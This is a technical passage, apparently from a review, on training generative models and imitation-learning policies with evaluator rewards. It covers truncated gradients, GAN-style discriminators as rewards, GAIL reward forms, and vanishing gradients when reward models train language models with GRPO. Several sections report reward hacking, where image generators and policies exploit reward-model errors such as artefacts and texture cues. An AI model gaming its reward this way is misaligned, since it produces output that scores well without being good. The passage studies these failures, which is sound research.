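Training is difficult because the same network runs at every sampling step. A parameter change at an early step alters the partly cleaned image, which then passes through all the later steps. Each later step multiplies the change's effect on the reward by some factor, as each layer of a deep network does. In a one-dimensional chain of 50 steps where each step multiplies an incoming change by 1.1, the first step contributes 107 times as much to the gradient as the last, and the total gradient is 1,164 times the last step's contribution. If the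 factor is 0.9, the first step contributes only 0.6% as much as the last, so the gradient carries almost no information about the first step's effect.

In *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, which introduced DRaFT, Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) found that gradients grew as they differentiated through more of the 50 steps in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Clipping large gradients helped, but did not match DRaFT-K, which differentiates through only the last K steps and treats the image entering them as fixed. In the toy chain with a factor of 1.1, K = 5 reduces the total from 1,164 to about 6. DRaFT-K also uses much less memory.

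The truncated gradient is biased because it omits the effect of every earlier step. *Reward Score Matching* (2026) describes a choice between an unbiased estimate that needs a prohibitive amount of memory and one that needs less but isn't guaranteed to be unbiased. In Clark and colleagues' experiments, the truncated gradient worked better. Performance on an aesthetic score fell as K rose above 10, and K = 1 gave the best reward for the computation used. Training on the last step alone still changed the whole image, because every step shares the same parameters.

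ReFL avoids differentiating through the full sampling chain by stopping at a random step near the end, predicting the clean image in one jump and differentiating the reward of that prediction. According to the survey *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025), AlignProp differentiates through the entire sampling process.

Training with the evaluator's gradient is very efficient when that gradient is usable. Clark and colleagues maximised an aesthetic score more than 200 times faster than earlier reinforcement learning methods, which used only the score. But the gradient also leads the generator sooner to pixel changes that raise the score without improving the picture.

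Clark and colleagues demonstrated this deliberately by using an image classifier as the reward. They prompted the generator for a bear, a dog or a mouse and rewarded it when the classifier labeled the image "cat". The fine-tuned generator kept each animal's shape but gave it cat-like textures, because this classifier relies heavily on texture.

Ordinary rewards had similar, unintended effects. Under the aesthetic score, images improved at first and then became nearly identical. One human-preference model made pictures more colourful but less like photographs, and a generator trained on several rewards sometimes added detail when the prompt called for a simple style. Clark and colleagues tried stopping early and penalising distance from the original model, but scaling down the learned parameter changes after training worked best.

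Generators can also learn to make such pictures without the pathwise gradient. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examined rewards for aesthetics, human preference and agreement with the prompt, and found that all of them gave high scores to images with unrealistic artefacts. Policy-gradient methods can exploit these errors too, so training without the reward model's gradient would not remove the problem.

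### Rewards learned from example images

If a frozen reward model goes wrong on images unlike its training data, one remedy is to train it on the generator's own outputs. Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Fake it till You Make it*, built a reward model called GAN-RM that needs no human comparisons. They collected 500 good images and trained a small classifier on top of a pretrained image encoder to distinguish them from the generator's outputs. They used the classifier's probability that an image belongs to the good set as that image's reward.

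GAN-RM uses a GAN's discriminator but does not pass its gradient to the generator. Liu and colleagues generated ten images per prompt and fine-tuned the generator on the highest-scoring image, or on pairs of the highest- and lowest-scoring images. This method depends only on the order of the scores, so a discriminator that gave every generated image a probability of being real between 0.001 and 0.002 would still produce usable pairs, although its gradient under the original GAN loss would have nearly vanished.

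They compared the pair method with DiffusionDPO, which trains on a million human-labelled pairs. ImageReward and PickScore are reward models trained on human preferences.

| Base model | Fine-tuning | FID | ImageReward | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | none | 72.06 | −0.04 | 19.46 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | DiffusionDPO | 68.15 | 0.18 | 19.87 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | GAN-RM | 63.61 | 0.24 | 20.03 |
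| SDXL | none | 62.83 | 0.79 | 21.24 |
| SDXL | DiffusionDPO | 63.24 | 1.03 | 21.63 |
| SDXL | GAN-RM | 61.95 | 0.89 | 21.31 |

GAN-RM did better on the older model, but on SDXL it won only on FID. The FID comparison also favours GAN-RM, because the 500 good images came from the same collection that Liu and colleagues used to calculate FID. In a study with 14 people and 50 prompts, participants preferred the fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 to the original in 74% of choices. The study did not compare the fine-tuned model with DiffusionDPO.

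Liu and colleagues also retrained GAN-RM on the generator's new outputs after each round of fine-tuning. Over three rounds, the FID of Stable Diffusion 1.5 fell from 72.06 to 66.20, then 64.98, then 63.61. There was no sign of cycling, but three rounds is a short test. When they used safe images as the good set, the rate of inappropriate outputs fell from 42% to 18%, but a measure of agreement with the prompt dropped from 0.70 to 0.59. A classifier trained to recognise safe images does not measure whether they match the prompt.

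Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Image as Its Own Reward*, update the reward during reinforcement learning. Their method, Adv-GRPO, generates 16 images per prompt and uses a policy gradient with group-normalised rewards. One version uses PickScore as the reward. Whenever the generated images score higher on average than a set of reference images, Mao and colleagues treat this as a sign of reward hacking and train PickScore to rank the references higher.

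The updated reward gave almost the same final PickScore as a frozen one, 22.78 against 22.82, but human evaluators preferred its images for quality in 70% of comparisons. Some bias remained, and training on PickScore still tended to reduce image quality relative to the original generator. Mao and colleagues also report an 85% win rate on aesthetics for a reward that checks whether text in the image is legible. That result is weak evidence about adversarial updates, because the text checker is a fixed program and they only added a score for similarity to the reference images.

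In another version, Mao and colleagues replaced PickScore with a classifier on a frozen image encoder, updated ten times per generator update. The classifier's hinge loss gives no further reward for an example once it is classified correctly by a fixed margin, which puts less pressure on the scores to keep growing. Evaluators preferred the results to the original generator's on aesthetics in 72% of comparisons. On a measure of similarity to the reference images, using 200 references worked about as well as using 1,000. *RAPID^3* (2025) uses an updated discriminator more cautiously, adding it to a frozen image reward when training small networks that speed up a diffusion model.

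These rewards still depend on which references are chosen. Mao and colleagues generated theirs with another image model, Qwen-Image, so a discriminator trained on them may reward that model's quirks as well as its quality.

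## What changes when the evaluator hands over only a reward, as in imitation learning?

GAN-RM and Adv-GRPO trained image generators on a discriminator's score without using its gradient, although it was available. In robotics the gradient usually isn't available, because a robot's actions affect its later score through its body and surroundings, and developers rarely have a differentiable model of these. Researchers in imitation learning, where a policy learns a task from recordings of an expert, therefore turn the discriminator's output into a reward and train the policy with reinforcement learning.

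### How GAIL works

The simplest way to imitate an expert is behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to predict the expert's action in each recorded state. Small errors add up, because a policy that drifts into a state outside the recordings has nothing to copy there and may drift further. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, proposed GAIL, which compares everything the policy does with everything the expert did. The discriminator takes a state s and an action a and returns D(s, a), the probability that the pair came from the expert. (Some papers, including this one, use D for the learner's probability instead.)

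In each round, the policy acts in a simulator, the discriminator takes a gradient step to separate the resulting state-action pairs from the expert's, and the policy takes a policy-gradient step with −log(1 − D) as its reward. The policy maximises its total future reward, so it can learn actions that lead back to states the expert visited.

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks. On most of the harder tasks, it reached at least 70% of the expert's performance with almost every number of demonstrations tested. On the hardest, humanoid walking, it matched the expert, while behavioural cloning never exceeded 60% of the expert's performance. Behavioural cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL on one task, reaching for a target with an arm. Training GAIL also took about as much interaction with the simulator as training the expert.

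The policy learns only from differences in score among the actions it tries. Like any policy gradient, this update does not use the discriminator's slope.

### Three rewards from one discriminator

Developers can turn D into a reward in several ways. The first two in this table are the saturating and non-saturating GAN losses with their signs reversed, and the third is the discriminator's logit.

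| Reward | At D = 0.001 | At D = 0.01 | Gap | Gap between D = 0.99 and D = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.009 | 2.30 |
| log D | −6.91 | −4.61 | 2.30 | 0.009 |
| log D − log(1 − D) | −6.91 | −4.60 | 2.31 | 2.31 |

An action with D = 0.01 is ten times as likely to have come from the expert as one with D = 0.001, but the reward −log(1 − D) is nearly the same for both. This matters less than it appears from the table, because many reinforcement learning algorithms correct for the overall size of the rewards. Ho and Ermon used TRPO, which scales each step to reach a fixed limit on how much the policy may change, so multiplying every reward by 1,000 would make no difference.

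Scaling the rewards can't help when the policy also produces a much better action. If a third action has D = 0.5, the gap between the two poor actions' rewards is 1.3% of the range across all three under −log(1 − D) and 37% under log D. A small error in estimating future rewards could hide the first gap but probably not the second.

The choice of reward also determines which divergence the policy reduces, by the same fixed-discriminator rule as in a GAN. Suppose the expert is the fair coin from earlier and the learner is the coin that lands heads nine times in ten. The optimal discriminator gives tails a higher reward than heads under all three reward forms, by 1.35 for −log(1 − D), 0.85 for log D and 2.20 for the logit. These differences are the gradients found earlier for twice the JS divergence, the softened reverse KL and the reverse KL, respectively. They match only if the discriminator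 is optimal and all episodes have the same length.

Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, compared these rewards in a study of more than 500,000 policies trained on ten simulated tasks. They drew most settings at random and reported roughly the performance a developer could expect from the best of 13 random configurations. They also tried a fourth reward, FAIRL, which equals −h·e^h for a logit h. It did much worse than the others, and clipping its largest values helped considerably. They suspect the poor results come from the exponential, which brings the reward to −742 at a logit of 5.

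The coin example suggests another reason. FAIRL gives heads a reward of 0.33 and tails −8.05, so it would push the learner towards even more heads. The reward rises with the logit only until the logit reaches −1. Above that the reward falls, which favours actions the learner already produces too often.

### Rewards that favour long or short episodes

Adding a constant to every reward makes no difference when the policy produces one output per prompt. In a control task it can change what the policy learns, because the policy's actions can affect how long an episode lasts. For example, a walking robot's episode ends when it falls, and most implementations give zero reward from then on. Each extra step before the fall can only raise the total if the reward is −log(1 − D), which is never negative, and can only lower it if the reward is log D, which is never positive.

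*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the first case with a task that has two states and a goal. The expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. A learner moves to state 2, returns to state 1, and then follows the expert's route. A fully trained discriminator gives D = 1/2 to the move from 1 to 2, D = 2/3 to the move to the goal, and D = 0 to the move back. The reward −log(1 − D) for these moves is 0.69, 1.10 and 0. If each step counts 1% less than the one before, the expert's route earns 1.78 and the detour 2.44. The detour earns more, even though the discriminator classifies the move back correctly, because a reward of zero for that move does not cancel the extra reward for repeating the move from 1 to 2.

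With log D as the reward, the policy may learn to end the episode too soon. Suppose a robot already walks exactly like the expert, so that D = 0.5 and the reward is −0.69 at every step. With the same discount of 1% per step, a long walk earns about −69. If the robot instead throws itself to the ground at once, with D = 0.001, it earns −6.9 and the episode ends.

A logit reward can be positive or negative, but early in training the discriminator easily distinguishes the learner from the expert, so most rewards are negative. Kostrikov and colleagues note that learners commonly respond by ending episodes early instead of imitating the expert.

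They also trained a one-legged hopping robot without any demonstrations. They fixed an untrained discriminator's output D at 0.5 for every action, so the reward, −log(1 − D), was a constant 0.69 per step. The robot reached about a third of the expert's performance and did better than behavioural cloning. A good result with this reward may therefore have little to do with the discriminator.

Kostrikov and colleagues removed the bias by treating the end of an episode as an absorbing state, which repeats forever. The discriminator scores this state like any other, so it can learn whether the expert's episodes also end there. If the learner matches the expert and D is 0.5 everywhere, the reward −log(1 − D) then totals 69 whether the robot falls or keeps walking. On a task where a robot arm had to touch a block as quickly as possible, −log(1 − D) failed completely without the absorbing state,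 even with 600 human demonstrations. Their full method, which scores the absorbing state and uses the logit as its reward, learned the task quickly.

The larger study supports this explanation. In five of the ten tasks, better behaviour led to longer episodes. Orsini and colleagues found that −log(1 − D) did much better than the other rewards on these tasks without the absorbing state, but lost this advantage when the absorbing state was used.

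After Orsini and colleagues corrected for length, the logit did best with demonstrations from a trained policy, and −log(1 − D) did best with demonstrations from humans. They suggest that this is because a policy may be unable to match a person exactly. For example, the human recordings varied in length, while the learner's episodes always lasted 200 steps. The reverse KL gives an infinite penalty for visiting a state that the expert never visits, whereas the JS divergence is bounded. But they had human data for only two tasks, opening a door and hammering a nail with a simulated hand.

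### Exploding gradients in policies without noise

GAIL needs many simulator steps, up to 25 million in Kostrikov and colleagues' comparison. They reduced this about tenfold with an off-policy algorithm, which keeps learning from actions that earlier versions of the policy took. The discriminator trains on the same stored actions, which is a form of the replay used to counter forgetting in GANs.

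These algorithms reintroduce the evaluator's slope indirectly. They train a value function Q(s, a) to predict the total future reward after action a in state s, then use a pathwise gradient through Q to adjust the policy's action in the direction that raises Q. Since Q learns from the discriminator's rewards, a sudden jump in those rewards can make Q very steep.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Gradient Explosion in Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, compared three algorithms with deterministic policies, which always choose the same action in a given state, with two with stochastic policies, which sample actions from a distribution. They ran each algorithm 11 times on each of three simulated robots, changing only the random seed, with −log(1 − D) as the reward. The deterministic algorithms failed in over 36% of runs on average, and the stochastic ones never failed.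 In one set of 11 deterministic runs, Wang and colleagues recorded exploding policy gradients in four. The successful deterministic runs, however, learned about ten times faster than the stochastic ones and often reached higher returns.

A steep Q can't be the whole explanation, because one of the stochastic algorithms also differentiates a value function. Random actions probably help by averaging the slope over nearby actions, as noise smoothed the step function earlier.

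Wang and colleagues offer a theorem to explain the difference. They model a deterministic policy as a bell curve with mean h(s) and standard deviation σ, and let σ shrink to zero. For a single action a, the gradient of the log-probability with respect to the mean is

(a − h(s))/σ²

If the expert's action differs from h(s), this grows without bound as σ shrinks. By the theorem, an estimate of the JS divergence's gradient becomes infinite in this limit, with a probability at least as high as that of such a mismatch. The theorem assumes an optimal discriminator, though a corollary covers some imperfect ones. When σ stays fixed, the gradient is bounded.

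The proof doesn't appear to account for another factor in the same formula, the policy's probability density at the expert's action. With a gap of 1 and σ = 0.1, the term above is 100, but the density is about 8 × 10⁻²², so the product is practically zero and gets smaller as σ shrinks. The product does explode when the gap shrinks along with the noise. If the gap equals σ, the product is 24 at σ = 0.1 and 2,420 at σ = 0.01. The theorem therefore doesn't establish that a large mismatch causes the explosion. In addition, the deterministic algorithms in the experiments follow the slope of Q and never compute this estimate.

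In the failed runs, the discriminator's probability for the expert's actions came very close to 1, and the learner's rewards were close to zero from early on. This looks like the perfect discriminator of GAN theory. A flat reward alone would not produce large gradients, but a sharp boundary between the learner's actions and the expert's might produce them through the value function.

Wang and colleagues propose a remedy called CREDO, which they describe as clipping the reward at 5. Their algorithm leaves an expert example out of the discriminator's training whenever the example's reward reaches 5, which happens at D = 0.9933. The discriminator therefore stops learning from expert examples it already classifies with great confidence, much as it does with the hinge loss in Adv-GRPO. With CREDO, the returns of the 11 runs varied much less on all three robots, and fewer runs ended with a return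 of zero. Wang and colleagues show these results in box plots and don't report how many runs still failed.

Clipping the policy's own rewards seems to have less effect. Orsini and colleagues found that it helped slightly with −log(1 − D) and not at all with log D or the logit. Wang and colleagues also argue that the logit is a safer reward because it reaches any given limit at a higher D. But for a limit of 5, −log(1 − D) reaches it at D = 0.99326 and the logit at D = 0.99331, which is almost no reason to prefer the logit.

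### Limiting what the discriminator can use

CREDO limits the discriminator's confidence by removing examples, while *Variational Discriminator Bottleneck* (Peng, Kanazawa and colleagues, 2018) limits how much information the discriminator receives. An encoder turns each state into a random code, and the discriminator classifies only the code. A penalty keeps the average KL divergence between the codes' distributions and a standard normal distribution near a chosen limit, which restricts how much information the code can carry about the state.

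The two sets of codes then have to overlap. When the discriminator trains on equal numbers of expert and learner states, the information a code carries about its label equals the JS divergence between the two sets of codes. A code can't carry more information about the label than about the state. Peng and colleagues limit the information about the state to 0.5, so as long as the penalty enforces that limit, the JS divergence stays below its maximum of 0.69. Adding noise directly to the inputs doesn't guarantee this.

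They adjust the penalty's weight throughout training to stay at the limit. A fixed weight that was too small gave results no better than GAIL's, and a large one sped up early learning but led to a worse final policy.

In their main test, a simulated humanoid had to copy acrobatic movements, each from one motion-capture recording. The table gives the average joint-angle error, in radians, over three training runs. The last row shows a policy trained on a reward designed by hand for this task.

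| Method | Backflip | Cartwheel | Dance | Run | Spin kick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 0.74 | 0.84 | 1.31 | 0.17 | 1.07 |
| GAIL, noise on the inputs | 0.42 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.21 | 0.95 |
| GAIL, slope penalty | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.64 |
| Bottleneck | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.34 |
| Bottleneck and slope penalty | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| Hand-designed reward | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.19 |

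The bottleneck helped most on the difficult movements, but for running, a slope penalty alone did as well. Combining the two gave a lower error than the hand-designed reward on dancing and running, although three runs are too few to be sure of small differences.

When the demonstration was a video instead of joint positions, only the policy trained with the bottleneck learned to run. Peng and colleagues found that the discriminator with the bottleneck had larger gradients with respect to the pixels than GAIL's, and took this as a sign that the bottleneck reduces vanishing gradients. But the policy's update doesn't use those gradients, so they are only indirect evidence that the rewards were more informative.

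Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis (2020) argue in *Lipschitzness Is All You Need To Tame Off-policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* that off-policy GAIL performs well only if the reward function is locally Lipschitz, meaning that its slope is limited around each point.

The limit might matter because small errors in the discriminator's slope can build up over an episode, which they can't do when a generator produces a single image. Suppose the reward's slope is at most L, and a small change in one state and action grows by at most a factor k by the next step. With a discount factor γ, the slope of the value function is then at most L/(1 − γk), provided γk is below 1. For γ = 0.99 and k = 1, this bound is 100L.

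Orsini and colleagues' results cast doubt on whether developers need to enforce this limit explicitly. Policies did very well on the four easiest tasks without regularising the discriminator. Regularisation helped on the harder tasks, and spectral normalisation was the best choice overall. But dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, and weight decay, which shrinks its weights, did about as well as a gradient penalty, even though neither was designed for adversarial training.

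An unregularised discriminator worked best with a learning rate of 0.000001, at least 100 times lower than the policy's. Slow learning may keep the discriminator from becoming steep. If so, these results are compatible with Blondé and colleagues' condition and are evidence only against the idea that an explicit penalty is always necessary.

Training can cycle even when the gradients are usable, and none of these limits directly addresses that. *C-GAIL* (2024) models the policy and the discriminator as a system of differential equations, much like the Dirac-GAN analysis, and adds a controller to create an equilibrium where the learner matches the expert. Its analysis covers a simplified one-step version of GAIL. In tests on five simulated robots with four demonstrations each, *C-GAIL* reports matching the expert's behaviour more closely than other imitation methods did.

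### A reward that outlasts its discriminator

If GAIL succeeds completely, the learner behaves like the expert and D is 0.5 for everything it does. All three rewards are then constant, so a saved copy of the final discriminator may be useless for training a new policy. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which Fu and colleagues introduced in 2017, tries to recover a reward that developers can use again. It gives the discriminator a special form:

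D = e^f / (e^f + π(a|s))

where π(a|s) is the policy's probability of choosing a, and f is a learned function. The logit is f − log π(a|s). When the learner matches the expert the logit is zero, but f still equals the log of the expert's action probability and so retains information about what the expert prefers.

AIRL then splits f into a reward g(s) and terms that compare the values of the current and next states. Peng and colleagues explain that g equals the expert's true reward plus a constant if the environment meets certain conditions. The constant is harmless when all episodes have the same length, but when lengths vary, it can create the same bias as an always-positive or always-negative reward.

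Peng and colleagues tested whether the recovered reward still works in a new setting by learning it in one maze and then using it, unchanged, to train a new policy in a mirror image of that maze. In a simple maze, the expert scored −5.1. Policies trained with AIRL's reward averaged −15.3 over five runs, and adding a slope penalty raised this to −9.1, about as good as any method with the bottleneck.

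In a maze with two internal walls, the expert scored 153.2, while policies trained on AIRL's reward scored about zero, with or without the slope penalty. Adding the bottleneck alone raised the average to 74.0, though scores varied widely between runs, and adding both the bottleneck and the slope penalty raised it to 156.5. During co-training, the discriminator can correct a fault in the reward once the policy starts to exploit it, but a frozen reward must already be right wherever the new policy will go, including places the old policy may not have visited.

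## When does a reward model leave a language model with almost no gradient?

Developers usually also freeze preference reward models before using them to train a language model. Training then maximizes a fixed function, so with exact gradients and small enough steps, the language model can't circle a solution as the Dirac-GAN does. But its gradient can still vanish, even without an adversary or disjoint supports.

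### Why equal rewards give no gradient

As the covariance formula implied, a constant score gives no policy gradient. If p(y) is the policy's probability of giving answer y to some prompt, and every answer earns the same reward c, the gradient is

E[c · ∇log p(y)] = c Σ p(y) ∇log p(y) = c Σ ∇p(y) = 0

because the probabilities always sum to 1. With the samples' average reward as the baseline, every term in the estimate is also exactly zero when all the samples tie. A prompt with only terrible answers provides as little gradient as one with only perfect answers.

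Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, extended this to near-ties. Let V be the average reward for the prompt, S the standard deviation of the reward under the policy, and L the number of tokens in an answer. Let γ be the largest factor by which a small change in the parameters can change the logits, the numbers that a softmax function converts into token probabilities. For rewards between −1 and 1,

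‖∇V‖ ≤ 6 L γ S^(2/3)

If S is 0.001, the bound is 0.06 Lγ. The covariance formula gives a tighter bound. With a softmax, each token contributes at most √2 γ to the size of ∇log p(y), so the gradient is at most √2 L γ S, or 0.0014 Lγ here. Neither bound depends on the average reward. Razin, Zhou and colleagues proved a similar result for PPO, a common policy-gradient method that limits how far each update can move the policy.

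Supervised training on example answers avoids this problem. Suppose the one right answer earns a reward of 1, all others earn 0, and the policy gives the right answer with probability p = 0.001. If that answer has its own logit, the slope of the average reward with respect to that logit is p(1 − p), or about 0.001. Supervised training minimises −log p, whose slope has size 1 − p, or 0.999. The logarithm removes the factor of p, just as it removes a small factor in the non-saturating GAN loss. The GAN's small factor comes from the discriminator's output, but here it comes from the policy's own softmax and would be there even with a perfect evaluator.

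### When the pretrained model never gives a good answer

Razin, Zhou and colleagues looked for such prompts in GRUE, a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets, using two small pretrained models, GPT-2 and T5-base. Three datasets contained many prompts with a low average reward and almost no variation in reward. In one of them, NarrativeQA, the model has to answer a question about a passage, but the pretrained model often continued the passage instead, so all its likely outputs earned about the same low score.

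On NarrativeQA, the more a prompt's reward varied before training, the more reinforcement learning changed its average reward (a correlation of 0.48). With supervised training, the correlation was only 0.05. Reinforcement learning also did worse relative to supervised training on datasets with a larger share of low-variance prompts.

Poor exploration could explain these results, since a model can't learn from a good answer it never samples. To rule this out, Razin, Zhou and colleagues used classification tasks with so few possible outputs that they could calculate the gradient exactly, without sampling. They first taught each network several labels per example, then rewarded only one label, which for some examples was not among those it had learned. Even with exact gradients, reinforcement learning failed to reach a high reward on those examples in a reasonable time, while supervised training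 did so quickly.

Adam did not help in these experiments because it rescales the gradient of a whole batch, so a prompt with almost no gradient still contributes almost nothing compared with the others. Higher learning rates, more random sampling and a bonus for varied outputs did not help either. On NarrativeQA, the default settings reached an average training reward of 0.10, and none of these changes improved on it. Supervised training followed by reinforcement learning reached 0.54.

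A supervised stage with only 1% of the labelled inputs and 40% of the usual steps still led to 96% of the final reward that the full stage gave. Apparently, this stage just gets the policy to produce some better answers, so that the rewards differ. The study did not use rewards learned from human feedback, so it does not show how often a preference reward model causes the same problem.

### Accurate reward models that slow learning down

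*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines when a reward model leaves a language model with almost no gradient. Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of answer pairs that it ranks correctly. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't measure the gaps between them. Those gaps determine the reward variance, which equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two sampled answers.

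The following example has four possible answers and two reward models with the same range of scores.

| Answer | Policy's probability | True reward | Reward model 1 | Reward model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | 0 | 0.98 | 0.1 |
| B | 45% | 0.1 | 0.99 | 0 |
| C | 10% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| D | almost 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Model 1 ranks every pair correctly, while model 2 ranks A and B in the wrong order. But nearly all of model 1's range separates D, which the policy never produces, from the other answers. If the policy has one adjustable logit per answer, its true reward initially rises about 36 times as fast with model 2 as with model 1.

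Razin, Wang and colleagues proved that the time needed to raise any reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the reward variance to the power −1/3. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. Because a gradient that starts small could still grow quickly, they also showed that its rate of change is small. For policies with one logit per answer, they proved that training can be arbitrarily slow with some perfectly accurate reward model but fast with an almost completely inaccurate one. At almost any level of accuracy, some reward models work well and others badly. *MMR1* (2025) gives a theorem in which expected improvement under a basic policy gradient is at least proportional to the reward variance.

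They tested this on Pythia-2.8B, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. A strong existing reward model supplied the "true" reward in place of human judgement. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of answers from the policy and from a public dataset, and made a sixth by shrinking the gaps between the true rewards without changing their order. The table shows three of the five trained models, all on the same scale.

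| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66% | 63% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64% | 76% |
| Trained on the dataset's answers | 0.314 | 59% | 76% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward, compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The policy improved much more slowly with the compressed reward than with the less accurate models. For the first couple of epochs, training on a learned reward raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward did. After one epoch, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true reward, and the average of variance and accuracy had a correlation of 0.94. These figures come from only a handful of rewards, one of them deliberately compressed, so the relation could be weaker or stronger among ordinary reward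 models. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the learned rewards and could fall, as the policy exploited their errors.

The variance also depends on the policy. Suppose two answers are equally good, but one reward model gives a high score only to the first and another only to the second. A policy that sometimes produces the first answer but almost never the second can learn from the first reward model but gets almost no gradient from the other. In a second experiment, Razin, Wang and colleagues used four public reward models, with up to 8 billion parameters, to train policies from the Pythia and Llama-3.2 families, with up to 3 billion. The best reward model differed from policy to policy. The one with the lowest score on a standard accuracy benchmark had the highest variance for every policy. Training against it increased the reward it gave by the most, but it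 was too inaccurate to produce the highest true reward.

If developers use a reward model only to pick the best of several finished answers, the size of the gaps between its scores doesn't matter, and a perfectly accurate model is always the best choice. Accuracy leaderboards are therefore more useful for this purpose than for reinforcement learning.

### Where the preference loss saturates

The Bradley-Terry loss can saturate too, but this affects the reward model's training rather than the policy's. If Δ is the score of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one, the loss is −log σ(Δ) and its slope has magnitude 1 − σ(Δ). This is 0.27 at Δ = 1, 0.047 at Δ = 3 and 0.00005 at Δ = 10. The reward model therefore learns almost nothing more from a pair that it already ranks correctly by a wide margin, like a discriminator that already classifies its examples correctly.

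The policy is trained on the score itself, which has no upper limit, so a ten-point gap between two answers is also a ten-point gap in reward. Saturation would affect the policy if developers first passed the score through a sigmoid. Scores of 6 and 8 would then become 0.9975 and 0.9997, shrinking the gap from 2 to 0.002.

Saturation could also harm the policy indirectly. If most comparisons pair a good answer with an obviously bad one, the gradient of the reward model's loss vanishes once the model separates the two kinds. Little training signal is then left for learning the finer differences among the answers a trained policy gives. In the experiment above, the reward model trained only on the dataset's answers had half the variance of the one trained on the policy's own answers. This result is consistent with this explanation but also with others.

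Razin, Wang and colleagues suggest training reward models to leave larger margins between answers. One way is to change the loss to −log σ(Δ − m). At a gap Δ of 3, setting m = 3 raises the slope from 0.047 to 0.5. They did not test this approach, but they tried multiplying all the rewards by a constant, which raises the variance. In preliminary experiments, this did not change the pattern of results. They point out that when the expected gradient is tiny, noise can dominate the sampled estimate, and scaling the rewards enlarges the noise along with the gradient.

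### Group-normalised rewards

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO, or group relative policy optimisation, which rescales the rewards separately for each prompt. The policy generates a group of answers, 64 in the original experiments, and a learned reward model scores them. Each answer then gets an advantage,

A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

which takes the place of the reward in the policy gradient. The group mean replaces a trained value function, which saves a second model about as large as the policy.

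If four answers score 0.0010, 0.0012, 0.0009 and 0.0011, the mean is 0.00105 and the standard deviation is about 0.00011, so the advantages are about −0.45, 1.34, −1.34 and 0.45. Scores of 10, 12, 9 and 11 would give the same advantages. A reward model whose scores are almost identical can therefore produce an update of ordinary size.

But the division enlarges errors as much as real differences, here by a factor of about 8,900. If the four answers are equally good and their scores differ only because of the reward model's errors, the advantages are still −0.45, 1.34, −1.34 and 0.45, and the policy still moves firmly towards the second answer. The division leaves the signal-to-noise ratio within the group unchanged, but it gives the group as much influence on the batch as one with large and reliable differences.

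In the four-answer example, normalisation would reverse the result, and the true reward would initially rise about 1.2 times as fast under the accurate model. However, this requires scores correct to well within 0.01, the gap between A and B.

*RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the squared error of the normalised gradient estimate has a lower bound inversely proportional to the reward variance. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found, as expected, that removing this normalisation improved both the quality and the variety of answers when a Bradley-Terry reward model supplied noisy rewards, but had little effect when the rewards were sparse and free of noise.

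### Should developers divide by the standard deviation?

Dividing by a group's standard deviation can't do much harm when rewards are right-or-wrong. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) points out that a group of up to 16 answers, some right and some wrong, has a standard deviation between 0.24 and 0.5, so the largest scaling factor is only about twice the smallest. Continuous rewards have no such minimum standard deviation. In that paper's tests on simulated control tasks with continuous rewards, dividing made almost no difference except in one setting, where it did worse. In two of these tasks, the spread of rewards was similar in most groups.

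Dividing rewards by their standard deviation can cause more trouble when the rewards are fractional. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) trained a recommender whose reward for an item was the share of up to 40 people who had named it. After the division, an item named by one person could earn the same advantage as an item named by all 40. One run diverged after about 850 steps, which the paper calls a worst case. Another run, with a control on output length, trained normally. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) notes that the division treats rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 much like rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. In that paper's diagnostic run, training without the division improved faster and reached a higher peak.

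The division can also change what the policy is trained to do. *AlphaBet* (2026) trained a model to forecast events, using scoring rules that reward honest probabilities. With the division, the model picked the most likely outcome about as accurately as without it, but its probabilities became too extreme.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) also objects that dividing by the standard deviation gives different weights to prompts of different difficulty. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) derives these weights for right-or-wrong rewards. A prompt's gradient is proportional to the variance of its reward without the division, and to the standard deviation with it. If the policy solves one prompt half the time and another 5% of the time, the harder prompt has 19% of the easier one's weight without the division and 44% with it. Whether this is a fault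 depends on how much developers want the policy to work on hard prompts. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* proposes Dr. GRPO, which subtracts the mean but does not divide. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, shows that Dr. GRPO's advantages equal those of RLOO up to a constant factor. Razin, Wang and colleagues used RLOO in their main experiments, so their results describe training without this division.

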